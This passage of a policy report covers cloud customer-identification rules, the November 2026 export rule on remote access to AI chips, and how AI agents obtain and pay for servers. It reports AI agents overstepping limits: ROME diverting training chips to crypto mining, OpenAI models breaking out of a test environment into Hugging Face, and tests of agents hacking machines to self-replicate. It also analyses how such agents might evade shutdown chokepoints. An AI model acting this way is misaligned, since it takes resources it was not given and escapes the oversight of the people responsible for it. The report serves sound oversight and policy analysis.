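- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account

It would then have to verify the identity of foreign customers only. If the customer was a company, the same duty would apply to its foreign *beneficial owners*, the people who own at least 25% of the company or substantially control it. This goes further than checking company papers, and would have required a host to ask who was behind a firm like Hypercore.

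Under the proposal, each cloud company would write its own identification programme, based on the risks of its services. It could use documents, other evidence or both, and would not have to ask for a passport or a video call. The programme would have to give the company a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. It would also have to state when the company refuses or closes an account it cannot verify, and how an honest customer who fails the check can correct the problem.

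The company would keep its records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. Every year it would certify to the department that its programme was up to date, and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

### Resellers and AI training

Resale was the weak point in the MaxiDed and RedVDS cases. The proposal would give American resellers the same duties as cloud companies. An American company could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme that met the same standard. The company would have to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller was not doing so.

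This would have made it harder for a careless reseller to keep its supply of American servers. But MaxiDed's merchants mostly rented single machines as ordinary retail customers, so a host would first have had to notice that they were resellers. The proposal also excludes the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It would have covered the servers in Arizona and Illinois that the GRU leased in 2016, but probably not the one in Malaysia.

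The proposal would also let the Commerce Department restrict a foreign person who had a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks, or of selling them to attackers. The department could restrict all customers from a country if enough abuse came from there. These restrictions would take effect 30 days after the department published its reasons.

A second order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, extended the plan to AI training. An American cloud company would have to report when a foreign customer used its machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding security flaws or choosing targets. The report would identify the customer. Foreign resellers would report such training runs to their American supplier, which would pass the information on. The department would define which models counted and update the definition as the technology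 changed.

Such reports would show who was building powerful models but give little information about who was using them, because a customer can rent a server and run a model that someone else has trained. Anyone can download the files of an *open-weight model* and run it on a powerful enough machine.

### Objections to the proposal

The department first asked for views in 2021, before drafting the rule, and received 21 responses from industry and other commenters. Most of those who addressed costs expected them to be substantial. Some thought identity checks would fail because capable attackers know how to avoid them. Others warned that the special restrictions would drive foreign customers to companies outside the United States.

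The department tried to reduce the burden by letting companies design their own checks and apply for an exemption if they followed good security practices to prevent abuse. Some commenters had opposed exemptions, arguing that they would leave gaps. The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 businesses. The upper figure includes every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably do not sell cloud services. Almost all of those resellers have 500 employees or fewer and would find it harder to set up an identification programme than Amazon would.

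The warning about capable attackers is partly right. The proposal would require companies to verify foreign customers, but a foreign attacker can claim to be American, as the GRU did when it posed as "Carrie Feehan" of New York. The duty to verify would apply only if the host had some reason to doubt that claim. The department asked whether the minimum information would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. Verifying every customer would close this gap but make the rule more expensive and more intrusive.

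Identity checks can still be worthwhile even if the best attackers get past them. RedVDS customers wanted cheap machines that they could replace within minutes. A check that took a day, or that required new identity documents each time, would have slowed their business even if some of them eventually passed.

Commenters asked the department to respect European and Californian data protection law. The department replied that the information was either not protected by those laws or exempt from them. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it considered too burdensome and unnecessary. The rule was aimed at foreigners, but cloud companies would have to hold payment details and internet addresses for all their customers. The department asked for comments on whether companies should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American. Identity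 records are also valuable to thieves, so the rule would limit access to employees who needed it.

### What became of the proposal

In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reports on AI training and contained the specific instruction to make foreign resellers check their customers. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, the basis for verifying foreign customers.

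As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have published a final version of the proposed rule. Companies would be expected to comply within a year of its publication. Without a final rule, American hosts still have sanctions and other laws to consider, but they have no general duty under this proposal to find out who is renting a server.

In early 2026, Congress was considering a narrower change, a bill to confirm that export controls can cover some foreign use of computers hosted in the United States. Putting it into practice would probably require more checks on customers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

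### The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For years they did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to an official opinion of January 2009, which held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that position in 2014. In 2023 it tightened the chip controls, making it harder for Chinese companies to buy chips for their subsidiaries abroad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out at the time that Chinese companies could still rent the chips from American and other cloud companies.

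The new rule narrows the gap. It is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for one set of customers may therefore need a licence to serve others.

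In export law, "knowledge" also includes being aware that something is very likely, and a company cannot escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement that data centres and chip exporters carry out "robust due diligence on their customers". They must look for direct and indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned.

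Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule took effect before public comment, which is open until 19 January. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt from this last requirement.

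### How many chips the threshold represents

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the measure that American export controls use to compare chips. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, explain how to calculate it:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

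Chips can work with longer or shorter numbers, and usually perform more operations per second with shorter ones. The calculation is repeated for each length the chip supports, and the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 of these chips exceed the threshold.

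The table shows the same calculation for two newer Nvidia chips, which reach their highest TPP with 4-bit numbers. The rents assume 30 days of continuous use at the median hourly cloud prices that Khan and colleagues collected in December 2025 for eight-chip servers.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip servers | Approximate rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
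| H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 758 | 95 | $1.5 million |
| B200 | 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 | 334 | 42 | $1.1 million |
| B300 | 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 | 223 | 28 | $0.8 million |

The earlier US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, offers a cross-check. It set quotas of 790 million TPP for many countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates this with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, almost exactly the figure for an H200.

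The threshold is low for a company that trains the most advanced AI models, but very high for most other customers. By June 2025, xAI's Colossus computer had 200,000 chips of the H200's generation, more than 260 times the number needed to exceed the threshold. RedVDS charged $24 a month for a server, while a customer at the threshold would pay around a million dollars a month. Even a customer who rented a server with eight H200 chips would reach only about 1% of the threshold.

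The threshold may apply to all customers from the countries concerned combined, rather than to each one separately. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering computing power provided to "companies" from those countries, and advises operators to consider keeping those customers' machines apart from the rest. Wiley instead refers to power provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. If customers are counted together, many small ones could take a data centre over the limit, so it would have to ask even small customers where their parent company is based.

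Linked data centres, meaning those that share resources and work as a single system, also have to be counted together. Two unconnected data centres would each have their own allowance, so a customer could rent more than 12 million TPP in total, and only somebody who compared the two sets of records could tell.

### Cloud companies as record keepers and enforcers

Before either rule appeared, Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed a broader role for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Borrowing the idea of customer checks from banking, they wanted the US government to make cloud companies identify customers who rented enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI, keep records about them and report high-risk ones. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses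 and suspend access at any time, while an exporter cannot switch off a chip it has already shipped.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) developed this into four roles for cloud companies. They would protect AI systems and infrastructure from theft and attack, keep records showing the government who was using large amounts of computing power, verify what customers were doing, and act against customers who broke the rules.

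Heim and colleagues argue that much of the verification would not require reading customers' data. Cloud companies already have information about how intensively customers use their machines, and could often use it to work out how much computing a job had consumed and whether the customer was training a large model or running a finished one. The government could then compare the result with what the customer had declared.

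Even this limited information can be sensitive. A competitor might use the size and timing of a training run to predict when a new product will appear, and some large cloud companies also sell AI models. Heim and colleagues recognise this tension between confidentiality and oversight. Reporting only runs above a threshold, and only to the government, would partly address it.

Customers can also avoid a single company's records by splitting their work among several companies, using a foreign provider or buying their own chips. Large training runs are harder to split than phishing campaigns because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Both papers call for international cooperation on foreign providers. Without it, strict countries would lose business to lenient ones, much as spammers moved from .cn to .ru domains when China tightened its rules.

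Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Egan and Heim wanted one that could change over time and would spare customers who were not developing advanced AI. But as chips and training methods improve, a fixed amount of computing produces a more capable model, so a threshold that works today will gradually miss more of the advanced models. Lowering it would subject more ordinary businesses to checks. To cover someone who rents one server to run an open-weight model, the threshold would have to be so low that nearly every customer would be checked, much as under the 2024 proposal.

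A cloud company acting as an enforcer may cut off a legitimate customer by mistake. This can immediately stop a hospital or an online shop from working, whereas a bank that closes an account usually leaves the customer's money intact. The 2024 proposal partly addressed this risk by requiring a way to correct failed identity checks. A scheme that also judged what customers were computing would need a similar way to resolve disputes over jobs, and that process would have to work within hours to be of much use to a business that had gone offline.

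## AI agents that obtain their own servers: tests and incidents

Cloud companies that check their customers expect a person or a company behind each account, but AI agents can now do much of the buying themselves. By summer 2025, two leading models were succeeding more than 60% of the time on simplified tests of the skills an agent would need to copy itself to a new server. In 2026, one agent paid for its own hosting in bitcoin, and another ran up a bill of $6,531 on its owner's Amazon account in about a day. People had set up both agents. Other agents used computing power without permission, by diverting their developer's chips or breaking into another company's systems.

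### Two kinds of agent

An agent combines a model, which chooses what to do next, with an ordinary program called a harness, which carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. The model and the harness can run on different machines, and this largely determines what the agent has to buy.

An agent built on Claude or GPT uses a model that stays on the AI company's computers. Its harness can run on a cheap virtual private server and contact the model over the internet, so the agent needs a server and a paid account with the AI company. The agent can copy its harness to another server, but not the model, because it never has the model's files. If the AI company closes the account, every copy that relies on it stops working, wherever it is hosted. Similarly, UNC2814's malware failed everywhere at once when Google disabled the group's account.

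Other agents run an open-weight model on their own machine. No AI company can cut them off, but they need far more expensive hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues ran one such model on two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and several smaller models on a single A100, an older chip. Khan and colleagues collected prices that work out to roughly $2,000 a month for one H200, a newer chip than either. That is about 80 times what RedVDS charged for a server.

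An agent can also rent access to an open-weight model from one of the many companies that host them. It then needs only a cheap server and an account, and if the company closes the account, the agent can look for the same model at another company.

### RepliBench and simulated sellers

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, which tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four areas: getting hold of the model's files, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there, and keeping that copy running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that financial services require.

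Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. The model had ten attempts at a task, and a single success counted as a pass. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded only 7% of the time would still score about 50%, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model has a skill at all, but a real bank or cloud company might well lock out an applicant who had failed several identity checks.

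AISI followed 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The five strongest models of that period did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. Their success at obtaining resources matters because a seller has the best chance to refuse an agent when it tries to buy something.

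However, the tests used simplified versions of real services, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. An agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four steps and could not retry, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It is also hard to predict from a simulated check how a hosting company's fraud staff would react to an odd order.

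In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged how well 19 studies supported fears that AI systems could escape human control. Three of them separately rated whether each study measured the right ability, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they found on it had conflicting findings. That rating describes the evidence and does not estimate the probability that an agent could replicate.

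None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never reach that standard for the most dangerous abilities. Testing whether an agent can get past a real cloud company's checks under a false name, for example, would mean letting it deceive the company. Their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the experiments and most of the incidents of 2026.

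### Copying a model to a hacked machine

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the later steps. Each agent started on a machine that held an open-weight model's files. The agent had to break into a second machine, install the model there and get it to answer requests. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese open-weight model.

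Some models refused the task in many of the runs. Air and colleagues leave these runs out of their success rates. The last column includes them:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
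| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The lower rates matter for an agent with its safety training intact. They are less reassuring for open-weight models because, as AISI notes, anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the tendency to refuse. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and developers have released stronger models since.

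In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy started the next attack without human help. The researchers had provided all four machines, each with a chip suited to running the model. Few of the machines that criminals usually hack could run a model of this size. NetNut's smart TVs, for instance, could pass on an agent's traffic but not run the model.

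The machines were also easy targets, each with one simple weakness and no further defences. The agent had instructions to break in and copy the model, so the experiment measured what the models could do, but not how often they would try it on their own. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure, when they already had access to a group of servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer scenario of this type, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services to free up resources. The agent does not have to find a seller in either scenario.

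OpenAI and Anthropic both consider self-replication important for the risk of losing control of AI, but they no longer use it to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from its list of thresholds for such safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release.

### Software that pays its own rent

In none of these copying experiments did the agent have to pay for a machine. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, studied that problem with EternalSeedBox, a program that rents virtual private servers and uses them to distribute freely licensed videos. It follows fixed rules and contains no language model. A person rents the first server and supplies it with bitcoin. After that, each server manages its own wallet and reviews its finances every twelve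 hours:

- If its lease has less than two days left, it sends its remaining bitcoin to the richest other server it can find and lets the lease expire.
- If the lease has less than 30 days left, it pays for more time.
- If it can afford another server and still keep a healthy reserve, it rents one and sets it up. The new server receives 40% of the bitcoin that remains after the costs.

The size of the reserve depends on a number called caution, which lies between 0.35 and 0.9. The figures that Dogariu and Pouwelse give fit a simple formula:

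reserve in days = 60 × (1 + caution)

The first server has a caution of 0.5 and must keep enough for 90 days. Each new server inherits its parent's caution with a small random change.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace that sells servers for bitcoin. With €10,000 and no income, the group grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 servers started and 190 expired. Servers with low caution multiplied faster when income was high. Servers with high caution survived no better when income stopped, contrary to expectation.

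The simulation shows that software can rent servers, renew their leases and multiply without a person or even an AI model, but not that real customers would pay enough to cover the rent. People also keep more control over the group than its name suggests, because every server checks the same online code repository once a minute and installs any change. Whoever controls that repository can alter or stop them all. Dogariu and Pouwelse want users to vote on changes instead. The servers also all come from one marketplace, which could refuse to renew their leases, much as McColo's upstream providers refused to carry its traffic.

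### Whether an agent can earn its keep

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out how an AI agent might become independent of its owner, in four levels. At the first level, a person pays for everything. An agent reaches the second when it can spend its own money and expects to earn at least as much as it costs to run:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

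Such an agent still depends on its host, or on an account that requires identification. The host can switch the agent off no matter how much money the agent has. At the third level, the agent rents more machines and copies itself to them, and it survives if new copies start faster than anyone can shut them down. At the fourth level, it also changes its methods when sellers or markets change.

Qu and colleagues think such agents could appear soon, but they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. In one case they cite, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some set-ups, or $168 a week. At that rate, the blogging agent would have had about $32 left for its server and everything else. In a test based on real freelance projects, leading agents completed 2.5% of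 the work to a professional standard. That result is from 2025 and probably understates what agents could earn now, because they have become much more capable since then.

An agent needs to break even mainly when nobody else is willing to pay for it. A criminal who earns millions from invoice fraud could easily pay $2,000 a month for a chip, and even a hobbyist could pay for a cheap server and some use of a hosted model.

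### Agents with their own wallets

In 2026 a developer named Roland used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to build an assistant that paid its own bills. The agent paid from a bitcoin wallet over the Lightning network, a system for fast, small bitcoin payments. It bought hosting and access to an AI model, and it set up a second, "child" agent. Alby (2026) calls this an experiment and says it was the first time an agent had done so.

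In this case, the agent bought its computing power from companies that accepted bitcoin. It used a hosted model, so it needed only a cheap server and a seller of model access, and it found both. But a person had built the agent and connected the wallet, and the first coins presumably also came from Roland or Alby. Alby makes bitcoin wallet software, so it has a commercial reason to present the purchase as a milestone. The case is good evidence that some sellers will serve an agent that pays in bitcoin, but it provides little evidence of how an agent would get the money without a sponsor, or how it would fare with a seller that asked for a passport.

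Another project, Conway, sells servers directly to agents. It offers a free template for an agent called an Automaton, which has to earn enough to keep running. When an Automaton first starts, it creates a wallet that also serves as its identity. It can then rent machines and use advanced models through Conway's cloud service, whose documentation describes the customer as AI. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, the agent regularly checks its wallet and its tasks, and spends less when money is short.

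A person still has to launch an Automaton. Under Conway's documentation, that person has the right to inspect everything the agent does. The documentation also includes instructions for the agent to survive only through honest work that others choose to pay for, and never to spam or scam anyone. These instructions may influence an agent, but they cannot stop someone from editing the template. Conway has more power over an Automaton because it can refuse to rent the agent a machine.

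A seller can use a wallet to recognize a returning customer, which is useful for building a reputation. The wallet doesn't reveal who launched the agent or whether a person is using it directly. The 2024 American proposal would have required cloud companies to collect every customer's name and address, which a wallet alone doesn't provide.

### An Amazon bill for $6,531

The most expensive documented purchase by an agent used an existing account and no wallet. In May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and a deadline for mapping DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise internet routing. The agent had to find out which machines on the network would respond to a connection. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports the incident, drawing on a description by the network engineer Lan Tian.

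The agent rented five machines with 48 processor cores each, and other services to distribute the work. It then repeated the order several times, which multiplied the number of machines and services. The owner noticed about a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

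The agent obtained the computing power through its owner's Amazon account. The account and card belonged to a real customer who had authorised the agent to use them, so it didn't have to deceive Amazon, and an identity check at sign-up would have made no difference. There is no sign that the agent obtained the machines for any purpose beyond its owner's task, which it seems to have planned carelessly.

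Amazon's spending alerts came too late to help. Its billing data, and the spending limits based on them, can lag by 24 hours, but an account's activity log records a new machine within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, recommends alerts based on that log and a rule that blocks expensive machines in any account an agent can use. Both measures would also help against an agent that was actually trying to gather computing power, as long as it could not change the settings.

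Schmidt also described a case in which human thieves obtained a small company's AWS keys, the codes that let software use an account. They spent $14,000 on Claude models in one day, through an account that normally cost $10 to $15 a month. No agent seems to have chosen to take the computing power, but the theft shows that a stolen key can give direct access to a hosted model, without a server full of chips. InfoQ points out that thieves can resell this access almost at once, whereas someone who steals computing power to mine cryptocurrency has to keep the machines running for days.

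The law may help sellers keep AI agents out of their customers' accounts. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that shops for people using their Amazon passwords. Amazon said the agent kept entering customer accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. According to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a guide by the law firm Alston & Bird, a court found Amazon likely to win on some of its claims and granted a temporary order against Perplexity. The order was on hold in July while an appeal continued. If the ruling survives, a customer's consent will not always be enough to let an agent use an account when the seller objects.

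### Computing power that agents took

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of an AI agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times. When the team compared the alerts with the training records, they matched times when the agent was running code.

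The agent had diverted some of the chips provided for its training to mining cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to a machine outside Alibaba's network. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The researchers regard the behaviour as a side effect of the agent's training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They then created examples of safe behaviour to train the agent on.

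ROME therefore took computing power that its developer had already paid for, and no seller had a chance to refuse. The researchers do not report that the agent copied its model to another machine or spent any cryptocurrency, so the Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) goes further than the evidence. Nor do they say how much it mined or who could have used the coins. Mining could in principle give an agent money without a sponsor, but there is no evidence that ROME planned to do this.

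A more serious incident became public in July 2026. During an internal test at OpenAI, several of its models broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without step-by-step human direction. They did not buy this access. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the case to distinguish full escape, which was still hypothetical in October, from breaking out of a test environment and breaking into other people's systems, which have both happened.

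When an agent causes damage this way, it can be hard to hold a person criminally responsible, because American computer crime law requires proof that someone acted knowingly or intentionally. That would be hard to prove if neither the developer nor the user expected the break-in. Alston & Bird expect courts to look at whether the people in charge ignored earlier warnings or deliberately avoided learning what their agent was doing. In civil cases in California, a company that developed or used an AI system now generally can't escape liability just because the system acted on its own. Victims can only use that rule if they know whose agent it was. OpenAI and Alibaba could check their own records, but for an agent on a rented server, the host's customer records may be the best place to start.

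## Which of these chokepoints would bind an AI agent

Where an AI agent's model runs largely determines what could stop it. The nearest chokepoint is the agent's account with the AI company if the model is hosted, or the supply of AI chips for rent if the agent runs an open-weight model itself. At current prices, renting enough chips for a leading model costs about $62,500 a month. The need for servers and domain names would hardly hold back either kind of agent, because both are cheap. Payment and identity checks would most hinder an agent that has no person to help it.

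### Agents that use a hosted model

An agent that uses a hosted model needs a server for its harness and an account with access to the model. The account is the better place to stop it, because only the developer and a few cloud companies sell access to Claude or GPT. The company that runs the model also receives everything the agent sends to the model, while a hosting company usually sees little more than traffic and billing details.

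But somebody has to notice an attack to cut it off. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that OpenAI's models kept running on OpenAI's own computers while they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped them by switching those computers off, but no human knew about the break-in while it was happening.

An agent that loses its only model account can't plan what to do next, as a human group could, because without the model its harness can only follow fixed instructions. It can continue only if its builder gave it a second account in advance or a person steps in. With a second account, the agent could apply for replacements faster than people could.

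The account is a weaker chokepoint if the agent uses an open-weight model that several companies host. The Chinese company Moonshot AI charges $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and $10 per million tokens of output, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026).

The server is even easier to replace. MaxiDed's merchants bought from 394 hosting companies, so an agent refused by one host could try hundreds of others that sell much the same thing. EternalSeedBox showed that even a program with fixed rules can order a new server. An agent could do this at any hour, probably faster than a human group.

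### The monthly cost of running an open-weight model

A self-hosting agent might want to run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November 2026 it ranked first among open-weight models, and 13th overall, in a comparison based on real users' tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). It is the same size as its predecessor, Kimi K3, so it should need about the same hardware.

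K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes. The chip maker AMD ran it on a single machine with eight of its MI355X chips. Nvidia's B300 has the same memory per chip, 288 gigabytes, so eight B300s should also be enough. The chip-rental company Spheron puts the minimum at 32 chips for Nvidia's older H100.

A B300 cost $10.85 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is roughly twice the December 2025 price, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. For the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 in actual transactions. The table uses these prices for 30 days, or 720 hours:

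| What the agent rents | Calculation | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A RedVDS server | – | $24 |
| Two H100s, enough for Qwen3.5-122B, the model that Claude and GPT copied in Palisade's test | 2 × $2.74 × 720 | $3,946 |
| Eight B300s for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8 × $10.85 × 720 | $62,496 |
| 32 H100s for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 32 × $2.74 × 720 | $63,130 |

These are minimum set-ups. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use of K3. Sixty-four B300s would cost about $500,000 a month, but they would serve many users at once.

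An agent would have to earn $2,083 a day beyond its other costs to rent eight B300s. The agent that made about $200 a week from blog posts would have needed 73 times that income. A successful fraudster could afford the rent, since the $7.3 million that H2-Pharma lost to RedVDS customers would have covered it for almost ten years.

Buying access to the same model from Moonshot is much cheaper. Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second without a break, and reads ten tokens for each one it writes. In 30 days it would write about 130 million tokens and read about 1.3 billion:

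129.6 × $10 + 1,296 × $2 = $3,888

The agent would therefore pay about 16 times as much to host its own model as to buy access from a seller, unless it ran many copies on the same chips. This makes it hard for a self-hosting agent to cover its costs through honest work, because it would be competing with agents that get the same model at the lower price.

### Replacing lost chips

Fewer companies rent out AI chips than ordinary servers, but an agent refused by ten of them would still have others to try. EconoTimes took its advertised H100 prices from 34 providers, and its sample probably leaves out many more. By comparison, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods that spammers advertised in 2010. Refusals by chip providers would matter more during a shortage, when providers can choose their customers and may prefer established companies with long contracts.

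An agent would probably take longer to replace its chips than a human group takes to replace a server. It would have to find eight available chips in one machine, or 32 with fast connections between them, and then install the model. Copying the model's 1.56 terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours.

Human attackers can also recover after losing all their servers. McColo's customers lost their control servers but could still plan their return. If a provider switches off the only machine that runs an agent's model, the agent stops running and cannot look for another machine. To survive, it needs either a person who will restart it or a second copy running elsewhere, which would double the rent to about $125,000 a month.

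### What a chip provider can see

Computing providers can clearly cut such customers off, and one view is that they can also find them. Heim and colleagues give an AI system that behaves like a computer worm as an example of something a provider might disable.

Finding the agent is harder. A provider's usage data may show that a customer is running a trained model, but many honest customers rent chips to do that. An agent with eight chips would look much like a small company with a chatbot, and the provider would need access to the customer's code or data to learn more.

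Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported identity checks with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Eight B300s at full speed would need about 29 years to reach that threshold, and running a finished model would not count as training. For smaller customers, Heim and Egan suggested that the government collect regional totals twice a year, which would not reveal an individual agent.

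No American rule now in force appears to require a provider to identify this customer. The November 2026 rule covers customers from certain countries, and eight B300s have less than 4% of the computing power at which it applies. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify this customer if it had become binding.

A provider would therefore most likely learn about the agent from a fraud victim, the police or its own security alarms, which alerted Alibaba to what ROME was doing. An agent that funds itself through crime will eventually cause complaints, but one with a sponsor or a legitimate income might not.

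### Domain names

Most agents can do without a domain name, because an agent can contact a model, a marketplace or another copy of itself without one. It needs a domain only if others have to find it, for example because it runs a shop, or if it imitates a company in phishing emails.

An agent could replace a domain at least as fast as a human group, because registrars already sell names to software through APIs. Much of the work that took returning booter operators about an hour is also easy to automate. A registrar can refuse the sale or a registry can disable the name, but this wouldn't stop the agent for long, because it could buy another name elsewhere.

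None of this depends much on where the agent's model runs. Losing a domain could cut either kind of agent off from its customers or phishing victims, but the model would keep running.

### Payment

An agent can replace a blocked cryptocurrency wallet faster than a human group can open a new bank account, but it loses any funds in the blocked wallet. The seller, an exchange or a stablecoin issuer could still block payments from the new wallet.

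*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), reports that new payment systems for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins because their value is predictable. An agent that relies on these systems risks having its money frozen, as happened to Garantex.

An agent may be harder to stop than a criminal gang in another respect. According to the review, American financial rules apply mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Ransomware gangs have to make that exchange to spend what they collect, but an agent that can buy servers, chips and model access with cryptocurrency does not. However, a self-hosting agent would need about $62,500 in cryptocurrency every month, and a payment of that size is much more conspicuous than one of $24.

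A wallet lets an AI agent pay without asking a person each time, but whoever runs the server can still switch the agent off. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, which Allen and colleagues consider a misconception. They distinguish two kinds of autonomy. A wallet provides neither *intelligence autonomy*, the ability to act on what a system perceives and has learned, nor *execution autonomy*, which includes resistance to being shut down.

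This is right for an agent on a single server, but less reassuring if the agent has paid to run copies of itself at dozens of hosts. Each host can switch off only its own machines and may not know about the others, as with the hosts that supplied RedVDS. Allen and colleagues recognise this danger. They call agents that nobody can shut down *unstoppable autonomous agents*, and leave open how anyone could detect and stop them on infrastructure that no single party controls.

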